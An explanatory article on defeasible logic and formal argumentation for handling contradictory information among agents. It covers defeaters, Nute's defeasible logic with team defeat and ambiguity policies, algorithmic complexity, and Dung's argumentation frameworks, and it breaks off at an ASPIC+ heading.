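# Defeasible Logic and Argumentation for Managing Disagreement in Multi-Agent Systems

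## What does it take to reason when agents disagree?

Defeasible logic and formal argumentation are methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information. Defeasible logic uses rules that normally hold but have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Formal argumentation constructs the arguments for and against a claim and computes which to accept. The two overlap heavily, and computer scientists use both in multi-agent systems. An agent is a program, a robot or sometimes a person that has its own knowledge base and can question other agents. Agents that gather information separately will eventually disagree, and each still has to decide what to believe.

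### One rule and two answers

*Argumentation-Based Multi-Agent Distributed Reasoning in Dynamic and Open Environments* (Monte-Alto, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) introduces the problem with an example about rain. Robot A can feel the wind but is blind. Its rule is that if it is windy and cloudy, it is going to rain. A feels wind but can't see whether it is cloudy, so it asks robot B. B answers yes, and A concludes that it is going to rain. A then asks robot C, which has a damaged visual sensor, and C answers no.

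A's information was incomplete at the start, because nothing in its knowledge base settled whether it was cloudy. Asking B and C filled that gap but made the information inconsistent, because A now has both "cloudy" and "not cloudy". These are contradictory literals, where a literal is an atomic statement or its negation. A's information was also uncertain throughout, since any sensor can fail and any agent can be careless or dishonest. These three conditions are distinct. If B and C had agreed, for example, A's information would have been consistent but still uncertain, because both could have been wrong.

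### Why classical logic fails here

Suppose A stores both answers and reasons with classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. From "cloudy", A can infer that it is cloudy or the bridge ahead is safe, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. A has also stored "not cloudy", which rules out the first part, so A concludes that the bridge is safe. The same steps can prove that the bridge is unsafe, or any other statement. One bad sensor therefore makes A's conclusions unreliable on every subject, including those unrelated to the weather.

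Logicians call this explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons and describes the family of logics that block it. Blocking explosion protects reasoning about the bridge but leaves A with no view on whether to expect rain.

Classical logic is also monotonic, which is a problem for A. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. New facts never invalidate a proof in geometry, but A should withdraw, or at least reconsider, its conclusion about rain once C has answered. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (Hunter, 2018) gives a simpler example, in which we conclude that a struck match will light, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn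 that the match is wet. A logic that allows this is called non-monotonic.

Giving up monotony altogether would leave very little structure, so logicians look for weaker guarantees to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) presents one of these, cautious monotony, as central to the field. It requires that if φ and ψ both follow from what an agent knows, ψ must still follow after φ is added to the premises. New information may overturn an agent's conclusions, but the agent should not lose any by adding a premise it had already inferred.

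### Rules, arguments and defeaters

The methods distinguish two sorts of rule to show which conclusions can be withdrawn. The conclusion of a strict rule always holds when its premises do, as in "penguins are birds". The conclusion of a defeasible rule, such as "birds fly", normally holds when its premises do, but contrary evidence can override it. A's rule about rain is defeasible because dark skies sometimes clear. In *Defeasible reasoning*, Nute describes this way of thinking as "other things being equal" reasoning, which assumes that the case at hand is normal.

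Monte-Alto and colleagues handle premises from other agents with mapping rules, which are defeasible rules with at least one premise that another agent must supply. If agent A knows that agent B concludes "cloudy", A may use that as a premise unless it has adequate evidence to the contrary. In their system, strict rules can use only an agent's own premises, so A can draw conclusions from what it learns from others only through rules it can later override, which seems the right way to treat hearsay.

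An argument is a chain or tree of such rules that leads from facts to a conclusion. A's argument for rain starts from the wind it feels and B's answer, and ends with the rain rule. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Pollock calls any information that can force us to withdraw such a conclusion a defeater, and distinguishes two kinds. In his example, we have seen many swans, all of them white, and infer that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. Then Simon, whom we consider very reliable, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that Herbert's word is good evidence for what he says. It gives us no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by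 luck, but it removes Herbert's objection, so the original inference stands again.

In the weather example, B's answer "cloudy" and C's answer "not cloudy" rebut each other. Suppose a maintenance robot now reports that C's sensor is damaged. This undercuts C's answer without giving any information about the sky. B's answer is then unopposed, so A can go back to expecting rain. Had A believed C instead, it would have lost its argument for rain, but it still couldn't have argued for a dry day because it has no rule for inferring one from "not cloudy".

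Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, set out the exact condition. Each line of an argument has a conclusion φ, the reason r that yields it, the earlier lines it depends on, and a strength s. The line defeats another line, with conclusion φ′, reason r′ and strength s′, when all of the following hold:

- r′ is a defeasible reason;
- s is at least as great as s′;
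- φ is either the negation of φ′ (rebutting) or the statement that r′ does not support its conclusion in this case (undercutting).

Because of the strength condition, one of two conflicting arguments can prevail over the other. Many later writers therefore distinguish an attack, which is the conflict before anyone compares strengths, from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds after the comparison. If A trusts B more than C, B's and C's answers attack each other, but only B's answer defeats the other.

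If A trusts them equally, each defeats the other. In Pollock's example, Jones comes into a windowless room and says it is raining, and then Smith, who is equally reliable, comes in and says it is not. Pollock concludes that we should withhold belief about the weather, a policy logicians call skeptical. A credulous reasoner would work out each consistent picture of the world, one with rain and one without, and choose between them later on other grounds. That can make sense when the agent has to act. For example, it might act on the picture with rain because carrying an umbrella is little trouble.

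Hunter uses "undercut" to mean an attack on a premise of an argument. In his example, the argument "the metro is efficient, so use the metro" is undercut by the reply that a strike has made the metro inefficient today. In Pollock's terms, that reply rebuts an earlier step. Both usages are common in the literature.

### Repair, vote or weigh

So far A has been sorting out its own beliefs. A group with contradictory knowledge bases has three options: repair the contradictions, vote, or keep the contradictions and weigh arguments when someone asks a question.

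Repair means pooling what everyone knows and cutting it back until it is consistent. The standard tool is the maximal consistent subset, a consistent part of the pool to which nothing more from the pool can be added without a contradiction. If A reports "windy", B reports "warm and cloudy", and C reports "warm and not cloudy", there are two maximal consistent subsets, one with A's and B's reports and one with A's and C's. A cautious group keeps only the reports that appear in both subsets, which leaves "windy". A slightly bolder group accepts whatever follows from each subset on its own, which gives "windy" and "warm". Repair is attractive because it produces an ordinary consistent theory, so classical logic is safe to use on it. However, the cautious version discards "warm", even though B and C agree on it.

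It can also throw away things that nobody disputed. Prakken (1993), in *An argumentation framework in default logic*, imagines a university library with these premises:

1. Anyone who misbehaves may be removed.
2. Professors may not be removed.
3. Snoring is misbehaviour.
4. Bob is a professor, and he is snoring in the library.

The facts in (4) rank highest. The university made (1) and (2), which rank equally, and the law faculty made (3), which ranks lowest. Together the premises are inconsistent, and dropping any one of them restores consistency. Methods that rank the resulting subsets by their weakest member drop (3), which implies that Bob may stay because snoring no longer counts as misbehaviour. Prakken objects that no one was arguing about snoring. The conflict is between (1) and (2), he argues, and should remain open because they rank equally. Moving (3) up the ranking would avoid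 the problem, but he replies that lawyers assign such rankings in general and in advance, and do not adjust them to get the right answer about Bob. The objection seems hard to resist, because the repair method depends only on which premises are jointly inconsistent and ignores the order in which an argument uses them.

*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The objection is hard to resist: the repair method looks at which premises are jointly inconsistent, and ignores the order in which an argument uses them.")*

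Repair also has a practical limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paraconsistent logic considers large databases that contain contradictions because of typing errors or multiple sources. Programmers have techniques for removing these, but some may stay hidden because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood.

Voting is much simpler. *Special issue on argumentation in multi-agent systems* (Atkinson, Cerutti and colleagues, 2016) lists voting procedures and markets, alongside argumentation, as ways to deal with differences between agents. A vote gives every agent a say and, ties aside, always produces an answer, but it ignores the agents' reasons. Two robots with broken cameras outvote one that can see, and the vote cannot take the report about the damaged sensor into account. Votes on connected questions can also produce inconsistent results. Suppose three robots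 all treat the rain rule as having no exceptions. One believes it is windy and cloudy and expects rain. Another believes it is windy but not cloudy, the third believes it is cloudy but not windy, and neither of these expects rain. Each robot's beliefs are consistent, but majorities hold that it is windy, that it is cloudy, and that it will not rain, which breaks the rule they all accept.

The remaining option is to leave every knowledge base as it is and build arguments only when a question comes up. This keeps the minority view, the reasons behind each view, and the chance to reverse a verdict when an undercutting defeater turns up. Bob's snoring, for example, still counts as misbehaviour. The drawback is that agents must repeat work for each question, and some questions get no answer, as with Jones and Smith. Agents also need weights to compare arguments. Monte-Alto and colleagues give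 each agent a function that scores its trust in the others, but let the application's developer decide where the scores come from. The method can work out what follows if A trusts B more than C, but whether A should do so is a separate and often harder problem. Groups can also mix the approaches, for instance by voting on which arguments to accept.

### Where the methods come from

Philosophers noticed defeasible reasoning long before anyone tried to program it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle, who discussed generalisations that hold only "for the most part". It next cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out in 1949 that a contract can meet the standard definition and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to the theory of knowledge in 1957, and Pollock introduced the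 distinction between rebutting and undercutting in 1970.

Pollock worked out a formal system in 1979 but didn't publish it until 1987 because, as Prakken and Horty quote him, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested". Meanwhile, AI researchers had invented their own non-monotonic logics. Pollock later called their accounts mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve. Donald Nute, who devised defeasible logic, was among those developing rule-based approaches in the late 1980s.

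In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) built a general theory around the acceptability of arguments. In his argumentation frameworks, each argument is just a point in a graph, and the arrows are attacks. Dung also proved that his most cautious standard of acceptability matches Pollock's 1987 method, provided no argument defeats itself. Prakken and Horty admire the later work but worry that it often gives up Pollock's realism about how people argue for technical simplicity.

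The earliest work applying argumentation to groups of agents that Atkinson and colleagues know of is a 1988 paper by Katia Sycara on resolving conflicts between goals through negotiation. A dedicated workshop series, ArgMAS, began at Columbia University in July 2004 with 20 participants, according to ArgMAS. The programme of the *First International Workshop on Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004) included a paper on when an agent may lie. The series ended in 2015, by which time the field had its own conference and journal.

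### Open environments

Much of this work assumes a fixed set of agents. In an open environment, agents may enter or leave at any time, so none of them knows in advance who is present, what the others know or whether they are reliable. If robots B and C leave and two strangers, D and E, arrive, robot A can no longer ask B about clouds as it did before. Monte-Alto and colleagues criticise earlier systems for assuming that an agent always knows the exact source of each piece of knowledge. In their own system, an agent can question any other agent present.

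The agents also can't rely on a common vocabulary. D answers that there are clouds in the sky, and E answers that it is overcast. Neither uses A's word, "cloudy", so A has to judge which answer is closer to it in meaning. Monte-Alto and colleagues would have A prefer E's answer, since a mostly blue sky can have a few clouds.

Agents also cannot assume that they are talking about the same situation. Robot F, in a distant city, sees clouds and feels wind but has no rule about rain. It asks A, which has the rule but doesn't know the weather in F's city. F must therefore send its observations with the question, and A must use them only for that question.

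Whether the system is open affects the choice between repair, voting and weighing. Repair requires pooling every knowledge base, which is difficult when the membership keeps changing, and a vote is easy to rig if one participant can bring in ten copies of itself. Much of the appeal of weighing arguments here is that it requires neither a complete pool nor a fixed electorate. It still requires some estimate of reliability, and A has no history with D or E on which to base one.

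## How does defeasible logic settle conflicts between rules?

Nute's defeasible logic gives an exact test for when one side of an argument has won, using no numbers, only a set of rules and a list of which rules override which. In *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues set out the version that most later work builds on. They point out that Nute meant the logic to be easy to implement from the start, which was unusual in the field.

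Defeasible logic works on a single pool of rules. If the rules come from several agents, someone must collect them first, although a later extension, Contextual Defeasible Logic, lets each agent keep its own. The pool can be inconsistent, so defeasible logic, unlike the repair methods, doesn't require anyone to discard rules beforehand.

### Five parts and four tags

A knowledge base in this logic has five parts:

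- **Facts** are statements that nobody disputes, such as "Ethel is an emu".
- **Strict rules** use a plain arrow: emu → bird.
- **Defeasible rules** use a double arrow: bird ⇒ flies.
- **Defeaters** use a wavy arrow: heavy ⇝ ¬flies. They can prevent a conclusion but never establish one.
- The **superiority relation**, written >, lists which rules override which. For example, the rule brokenWing ⇒ ¬flies is superior to bird ⇒ flies.

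Nute's defeaters are a narrower category than Pollock's. An agent that contributes "heavy ⇝ ¬flies" warns that a heavy animal might not fly, without asserting that it can't. The warning counts against every rule for "flies", whereas Pollock's undercutting defeaters each target one inference.

The superiority relation between rules cannot contain cycles, and it matters only between rules with opposite conclusions. The relation is an input to the logic, and users can base it on how specific the rules are, on rank within an organisation, or on trust in whoever supplied each rule.

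Each conclusion carries one of four tags:

- +Δq means that q is definitely provable, from facts and strict rules alone.
- −Δq means that q is demonstrably not definitely provable.
- +∂q means that q is defeasibly provable.
- −∂q means that q is demonstrably not defeasibly provable.

The minus sign in −∂cloudy means that there is no adequate case for "cloudy". It differs from the negation in +∂¬cloudy, which means that there is an adequate case for "not cloudy". When robots B and C disagree about the clouds and neither outranks the other, the results are −∂cloudy and −∂¬cloudy, which amounts to Pollock's advice to withhold belief.

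A proof is a list of tagged literals, each of which follows from earlier lines. A literal q is tagged +Δ if it is a fact, or if all the premises of some strict rule for q are already tagged +Δ. For +∂, we must also consider the case for ∼q, the opposite of q. In the table below, A(r) is the set of premises of rule r, R[q] is the set of all rules for q, and Rsd[q] is the same set without the defeaters. We may add +∂q to a proof if clause (1) holds, or if (2.1), (2.2) and (2.3) all hold.

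| Clause | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | +Δq | q is definitely provable |
| (2.1) | ∃r ∈ Rsd[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a | some strict or defeasible rule for q has only defeasibly provable premises |
| (2.2) | −Δ∼q | the opposite of q is demonstrably not definitely provable |
| (2.3) | ∀s ∈ R[∼q]: (2.3.1) or (2.3.2) | every rule s against q, defeaters included, fails in at least one of these ways: |
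| (2.3.1) | ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a | s has a premise that is demonstrably not defeasibly provable |
| (2.3.2) | ∃t ∈ Rsd[q]: t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a | some rule t for q is superior to s and has only defeasibly provable premises |

The condition for −∂q reverses the condition for +∂q. It requires −Δq and at least one of the following: every strict or defeasible rule for q has a premise tagged −∂; ∼q is definitely provable; or some rule against q has only provable premises and no applicable rule for q is superior to it.

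Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* gives an example with two birds. Ethel is an emu, so she is a bird, and the rule that birds fly applies to her. She is also presumably heavy, so the defeater applies too, and since no rule outranks it, the result is −∂flies. Nor can the theory prove that she doesn't fly, because the only rule for that conclusion requires a broken wing, and no rule suggests that she has one. The theory contains nothing about Tweety except that Tweety is a bird, so "heavy" and "broken wing" both get −∂. Clause (2.3.1) then discards the objections, and +∂flies follows. Because objections without supporting evidence are discarded, an agent can still reach a conclusion from incomplete information.

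In *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues cite two guarantees Billington had proved. No literal ever carries both +∂ and −∂, and a literal and its negation can both carry +∂ only if both are definitely provable. Contradictions can therefore come only from the facts and strict rules, and the logic can't resolve them there. If B and C enter "cloudy" and "not cloudy" as facts, the logic will accept both. Sensor readings from fallible agents are safer as defeasible rules without premises, because other rules can override them. Even two contradictory facts have limited effect, because the logic has no "or" that would let a contradiction about clouds lead to conclusions about the bridge.

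A strict rule works like a defeasible rule when its premises are only presumed true. If Ethel is presumably an emu, the strict rule "emus are birds" supports the conclusion that she is a bird, but an opposing rule of equal rank can block it. Antoniou and colleagues concede that this may look counterintuitive.

### Team defeat

Lam, Governatori and Riveret, in *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic*, imagine a crusader who receives orders from four people. The general and the bishop tell him to kill the enemy, while the captain and the priest tell him not to. Each order is a rule:

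- r1: general ⇒ kill
- r2: bishop ⇒ kill
- s1: captain ⇒ ¬kill
- s2: priest ⇒ ¬kill

The general outranks the captain (r1 > s1) and the bishop outranks the priest (r2 > s2), but there is no ranking between army and church. To test "kill", we start with r1, whose premise is a fact, so clause (2.1) holds. Clause (2.2) holds because no fact or strict rule forbids killing. Clause (2.3) requires each opposing order to be overridden. The general's order overrides the captain's, and the bishop's overrides the priest's, so +∂kill follows by team defeat, although neither r1 nor r2 is superior to both s1 and s2.

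A variant without team defeat requires a single rule that is superior to every applicable opposing rule. The crusader example has no such rule, so neither "kill" nor "not kill" follows. Lam and colleagues call team defeat natural but note that many argumentation systems lack it.

Dropping team defeat makes the logic more cautious about the crusader's orders, but not about every conclusion. Suppose the crusader's horse normally stays in the stable, but normally doesn't if the crusader is to kill the enemy, and neither rule outranks the other. With team defeat, "kill" is provable, so both rules apply and nothing follows about where the horse is. Without team defeat, "kill" is unprovable, so only the first rule applies and it follows that the horse stays in the stable. Antoniou and colleagues use a theory with this structure to show that each version can prove things the other cannot.

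Which version a programmer builds matters less than one might expect, because each can simulate the other. Maher (2012) proved this in *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics*, using translations that still work when applied to only part of a theory.

The size of a team makes no difference. If the general's order is superior to each captain's order, it prevails against ten captains just as it does against one, which gives some protection against an agent that brings in copies of itself. However, a single unranked opposing rule is enough to block a conclusion. In an open environment, where new agents arrive unranked, each one has something close to a veto over defeasible conclusions until someone ranks its rules.

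### When ambiguity spreads

A literal is ambiguous when there is a case for it and a case against it, and superiority doesn't decide between them. Lam and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a criminal trial. Let four agents contribute one rule each:

- r1, from one witness: evidence1 ⇒ responsible
- r2, from another witness: evidence2 ⇒ ¬responsible
- r3, from the court: ⇒ ¬guilty
- r4, from the prosecutor: responsible ⇒ guilty

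In the theory, *a* means "responsible" and *b* means "not guilty". The theory has rules for both *a* and not-*a*, a default rule for *b*, and a rule that derives not-*b* from *a*. No rule is superior to any other.

Under the conditions in the table, r1 and r2 block each other, which gives −∂responsible. The prosecutor's rule needs responsible as a premise, so clause (2.3.1) removes the rule, and +∂¬guilty follows. Logicians call this policy ambiguity blocking because the doubt about responsibility does not carry over to the conclusion about guilt.

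Ambiguity propagation makes objections harder to dismiss. It uses support, which is weaker than proof. A literal has support when a chain of rules leads to it and no superior rule with proven premises breaks the chain. Under this policy, we may ignore an opposing rule in (2.3.1) only if one of its premises lacks even support. "Responsible" has support from the first witness, so the prosecutor's rule still counts against "not guilty". No rule outranks the prosecutor's, so "not guilty" does not follow, and neither does "guilty". Logicians write δ instead of ∂ for provability under this policy, and σ for support.

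Ranking r3 above r4 would restore the acquittal here, but it would also acquit defendants whose responsibility was beyond dispute.

The trial example supports blocking, since a presumption of innocence is supposed to hold when the evidence is evenly balanced. Blocking also gives more answers, which is useful to an agent that has to act. But it causes trouble when further conclusions depend on the verdict. Lam and colleagues add a rule that innocent defendants receive compensation for wrongful accusation. Under blocking, the defendant is compensated even though nobody has refuted the evidence of responsibility, while under propagation the claim for compensation fails.

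Antoniou and colleagues suggest propagation for cases where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, because it yields fewer conclusions. They also cite Lynn Stein's argument that blocking produces unnatural patterns of conclusions in longer examples. Neither policy seems right for a whole legal system. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) allows both by letting whoever writes a rule set a standard of proof for an individual premise. A rule on compensation can then require that "not guilty" be provable under propagation, as a version of "beyond reasonable doubt", while the rest of the case uses blocking.

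Dishonest agents can exploit either policy. With blocking, an accomplice can secure an acquittal by contradicting the prosecution's witness. With propagation, a malicious accuser can prevent an acquittal by supplying a single unrefuted reason to think the defendant is responsible. Research on strategic argumentation studies such moves.

Lam and colleagues report a theorem that, with team defeat, everything provable under propagation is also provable under blocking. An agent could therefore run both and treat the conclusions provable only under blocking as dependent on an unsettled dispute. Maher showed that neither policy can simulate the other in the relevant sense, so the agent would need two programs or one that handles both policies.

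### Speed and its price

Maher proved that an algorithm can compute every conclusion of a theory without variables in O(N) steps, where N is the number of symbols in the theory, so doubling the rule base roughly doubles the work. Cautious reasoning in default logic, an older alternative, is Π₂ᵖ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even a version of default logic with simpler syntax than Nute's logic is co-NP-hard.

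The algorithm first rewrites the theory without defeaters or superiority. It introduces extra literals that record, for example, whether a stronger rule has overridden a given rule, and the theory grows by at most a constant factor. It also adds a defeasible copy of each strict rule. The rest is a process of deletion:

1. Take a conclusion that is already established.
2. If it shows that p is provable, strike p from the premises of the rules that use it. A rule with no premises left gives a tentative reason for its conclusion.
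3. If it shows that p is unprovable, delete the rules that need p. A literal with no rules left has no reason in its favour.
4. Compare each affected literal with its opposite. If q has a tentative reason and ∼q has neither a tentative reason nor a strict proof, add +∂q.

The algorithm treats strict and defeasible proofs separately, but both follow this pattern. It strikes out each premise at most once and deletes each rule at most once, and each comparison takes constant time, so the total time is linear. Team defeat takes no extra time, because the algorithm never has to search through combinations of rules. In practice, Maher found that the initial rewriting added a large constant overhead. Even so, Antoniou and colleagues describe a system, Deimos, that could answer queries over hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules.

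Much of the speed comes from limits on what the logic can express. A rule connects only literals, so it can't have "cloudy or foggy" as its conclusion. A literal conflicts only with its own negation, so if one agent reports that a courier is in Paris and another that she is in London, the reports don't conflict until someone adds rules that being in one city implies not being in the other.

Defeasible logic also doesn't support reasoning by cases. Suppose one agent reports that the courier turned left at a fork and an equally reliable agent reports that she did not. Either way, she would normally reach the depot. Most people would expect her there, but defeasible logic doesn't allow that conclusion because it can prove neither that she turned left nor that she didn't. Default logic does allow it, because it builds a separate consistent set of conclusions from each report, and she reaches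 the depot in both.

Loops seem to be the most serious limitation for groups of agents. Given only the rule p ⇒ p, we can see that p will never be provable, but the logic can't establish −∂p. Suppose two agents each believe a rumour only because the other does, and the rumour, if true, would count against a third agent's claim. The rumour never gets the tag −∂, so the objection is never ruled out and the claim stays unproved. A variant that uses the well-founded semantics, a method from logic programming that detects such loops, would reject the rumour and allow the third agent's claim to be proved. Maher expected that variant to take quadratic time, which may be acceptable where gossip is likely.

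The linear bound also applies only to theories without variables. A rule such as "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" stands for one rule per combination of people, and writing them all out can take exponential time. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant designed for large rule bases, and it also takes linear time for theories without variables and exponential time in general.

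### Current versions

Spindle-Rust, an open-source program descended from an Australian reasoner called SPINdle, prints the four tags as +D, −D, +d and −d. It adds two features that suit rules from several agents. Each claim can name its source, and each source can have a trust value between 0 and 1, which users must supply and which declines over time. According to the program's documentation, strict rules always override defeasible ones, which differs from the original logic when the strict rule's premises are only defeasible. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) describes a broader programming system in which developers can adapt the theory of defeat to their own domain.

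*Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (Billington, 2026) lists 17 principles for a logic of plausible reasoning, 14 of them necessary, and defines a new system, Plausible Logic, that satisfies all 14 and one of the three optional ones. One necessary principle is that the logic must not automatically join two plausible statements into one. If a lottery draws one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it is likely that 1 will not come up and likely that 2 will not come up, but unlikely that both will fail to come up, since 3 would then have to win. Nute's logic can run into this problem, because a rule with two premises applies as soon as each is provable separately. Plausible Logic has eight reasoning algorithms because, Billington argues, one situation can support several sensible sets of conclusions, just as blocking and propagation can reach different conclusions from the same rules.

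### From proofs to arguments

The tags record which claims stand, but a person who disputes a verdict will want to see the arguments. Governatori and Maher (2000), in *An Argumentation-Theoretic Characterization of Defeasible Logic*, defined the logic's meaning in terms of arguments, and Governatori, Maher and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, covered both ambiguity policies. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, restated the ambiguity-blocking version for theories that have only facts and defeasible rules, assuming that superiority has already been removed by rewriting the theory.

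An argument is a tree of rules that starts from facts, and its proper sub-arguments are the smaller trees inside it. One argument attacks another when any of its conclusions contradicts any of the other's. The remaining definitions concern a set S of arguments:

- S supports an argument if it contains all of that argument's proper sub-arguments.
- S undercuts an argument if it supports some argument that attacks one of its proper sub-arguments. This is closer to Hunter's use of "undercut" than to Pollock's.
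- An argument is acceptable with respect to S if it is finite and S undercuts every argument that attacks it.

We start with the empty set, collect every argument that is acceptable with respect to it, and repeat with each resulting set. Every argument collected this way is justified. An argument is rejected if one of its proper sub-arguments is rejected, or if the justified arguments support one of its attackers. Di Florio and colleagues state the theorem that links the two approaches, in which justified conclusions correspond to +∂ and rejected ones to −∂.

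In the trial, the first round justifies only the two pieces of evidence, which nothing attacks. This evidence supports the second witness's argument for "not responsible", which attacks a step inside the prosecutor's argument for "guilty". The prosecutor's argument is therefore undercut, and "not guilty" becomes justified in the next round. The second witness's argument never becomes justified, because the first witness's argument attacks it and is not undercut. It can still disable the prosecutor's argument, which is how blocking works in terms of arguments.

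Di Florio and colleagues also ask when a justified conclusion would survive any further facts that the rules could take into account. In their example, a firm's credit licence normally permits it to lend, but the firm is insolvent, which leads to a ban that overrides the licence. The explanation based on insolvency is stable because no additional fact can overturn it, whereas one based on the licence alone would be overturned if the insolvency became known. Checking stability is co-NP-complete, so an agent in an open environment can quickly work out what follows from what it knows now, but may need far longer to determine whether the answer could change.

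Defeasible logic only partly matches Dung's abstract frameworks. His most cautious standard, grounded semantics, corresponds to the variant of defeasible logic that propagates ambiguity and lacks team defeat. In the trial, it accepts neither witness, so it leaves "not guilty" undecided, because only an accepted argument can defend another. Lam and colleagues explain that blocking ambiguity would require a second attack relation. Team defeat, they add, would require each argument to be a set of proof trees, so that the general's and the bishop's orders could count as one argument.

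## Which arguments can be accepted together?

Defeasible logic settles conflicts by comparing rules. Dung's 1995 theory starts with whole arguments and represents only which ones attack which others. Those attacks are enough to work out which arguments an agent can accept together, whether the arguments come from one knowledge base or from twenty agents.

Dung bases the theory on an old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so neither side is more to blame. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify his own side's refusal. If nobody answers that charge, it defeats the reply, and the original accusation stands.

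### Frameworks and extensions

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of the attacks between them. Suppose robot A has to collect a parcel and has six arguments, some from its own records and some from other robots:

- **Log:** The maintenance log lists C's camera as broken, so C's reports about the road are not evidence.
- **Blocked:** C reports a fallen tree, so the road is blocked.
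- **Collect:** The road is open, so A can collect the parcel today.
- **North:** D saw the parcel in the north depot, so it is there.
- **South:** E saw the parcel in the south depot, so it is there.
- **Replace:** Neither depot has the parcel, so A should order a replacement.

Log attacks Blocked, and Blocked attacks Collect. North and South attack each other because there is only one parcel, and each also attacks Replace.

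Dung's definitions concern a set S of arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
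- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

To find the grounded extension, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. We start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

1. F(∅) = {Log}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, and Log is the only one.
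2. F({Log}) = {Log, Collect}. Collect's one attacker is Blocked, and Log attacks Blocked.
3. F({Log, Collect}) = {Log, Collect}. Nothing new appears, so this is the grounded extension.

A can't accept North at any step, because its only attacker is South, and the only argument that attacks South is North itself, which A hasn't yet accepted. Preferred extensions can include more arguments, because the members of a set can defend themselves and each other from the start. Once North is in the set, it attacks South and so defends itself. The same is true of South, so there are two preferred extensions, {Log, Collect, North} and {Log, Collect, South}. Both are also stable, since each attacks every argument outside it.

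Dung proved that every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty.

### Labellings

An extension lists what an agent accepts but doesn't separate what it should reject from what it should leave open. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, re-examined Dung's semantics by asking what any treatment of recovering arguments must satisfy, and labellings came out of that work. A labelling marks each argument "in", "out" or "undecided":

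- An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out.
- It is out exactly when at least one attacker is in.
- It is undecided when no attacker is in but at least one is undecided.

The labellings that obey these rules match the complete extensions one for one. The grounded labelling has the fewest arguments in. A preferred labelling has a set of "in" arguments that no other such labelling enlarges, and a stable labelling has no undecided arguments. The parcel example comes out as follows:

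| Argument | Grounded | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | in | in | in |
| Blocked | out | out | out |
| Collect | in | in | in |
| North | undecided | in | out |
| South | undecided | out | in |
| Replace | undecided | out | out |

The third label is useful to an agent that can ask questions. A has a reason to ask another robot about the depots, but no reason to investigate the fallen tree further.

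### What each semantics does with a disagreement

Grounded semantics leaves the balanced dispute between D and E undecided, so A learns that it can make the trip but not where to go. Preferred semantics returns each defensible position, so A gets two complete plans and can choose between them using another criterion, such as which depot is nearer.

When there are several extensions, a single argument can be accepted in two senses. It is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. North and South are both credulously accepted, but no extension contains both, so A can't accept all the credulously accepted arguments together.

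Grounded semantics doesn't simply give the overlap of the preferred extensions. D and E conflict over where the parcel is, but both imply that a depot has it, so both preferred extensions reject Replace. Grounded semantics leaves Replace undecided. We can add a seventh argument, Budget, which Replace attacks: "A will not need a replacement, so it will stay within budget." Both preferred extensions accept Budget, but grounded semantics leaves it undecided. This pattern is called floating reinstatement, because Budget is reinstated whether D or E is accepted.

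The case for that recovery is that it doesn't matter for A which robot is right if both accounts lead to the same conclusion, but a flat contradiction between two witnesses is also some evidence that neither is reliable. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) quotes John Horty's remark that most people to whom he had shown an example of this kind were suspicious of the conclusion. The abstract framework can represent this suspicion only if someone adds it as another argument, such as one that attacks both North and South.

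A stable extension must settle every argument, and some frameworks have none. Dung's smallest example is a single argument that attacks itself, where the empty set is preferred but no stable extension exists. A ring of three robots, each calling the next a liar, has the same effect. Adding that ring to the parcel example, even with no attacks between the two, would leave the whole framework without a stable extension, so A would lose its verdict on the road as well. This resembles explosion in classical logic, though it is milder, and it is a poor property for an open environment, where any newcomer can contribute a self-defeating argument. Dung used the stable marriage problem, in which people must be paired so that no two would rather leave their partners for each other, to argue that a framework without a stable extension can still be meaningful. Some researchers had taken the missing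 extension as a sign of a bug in the knowledge base.

### ASPIC+

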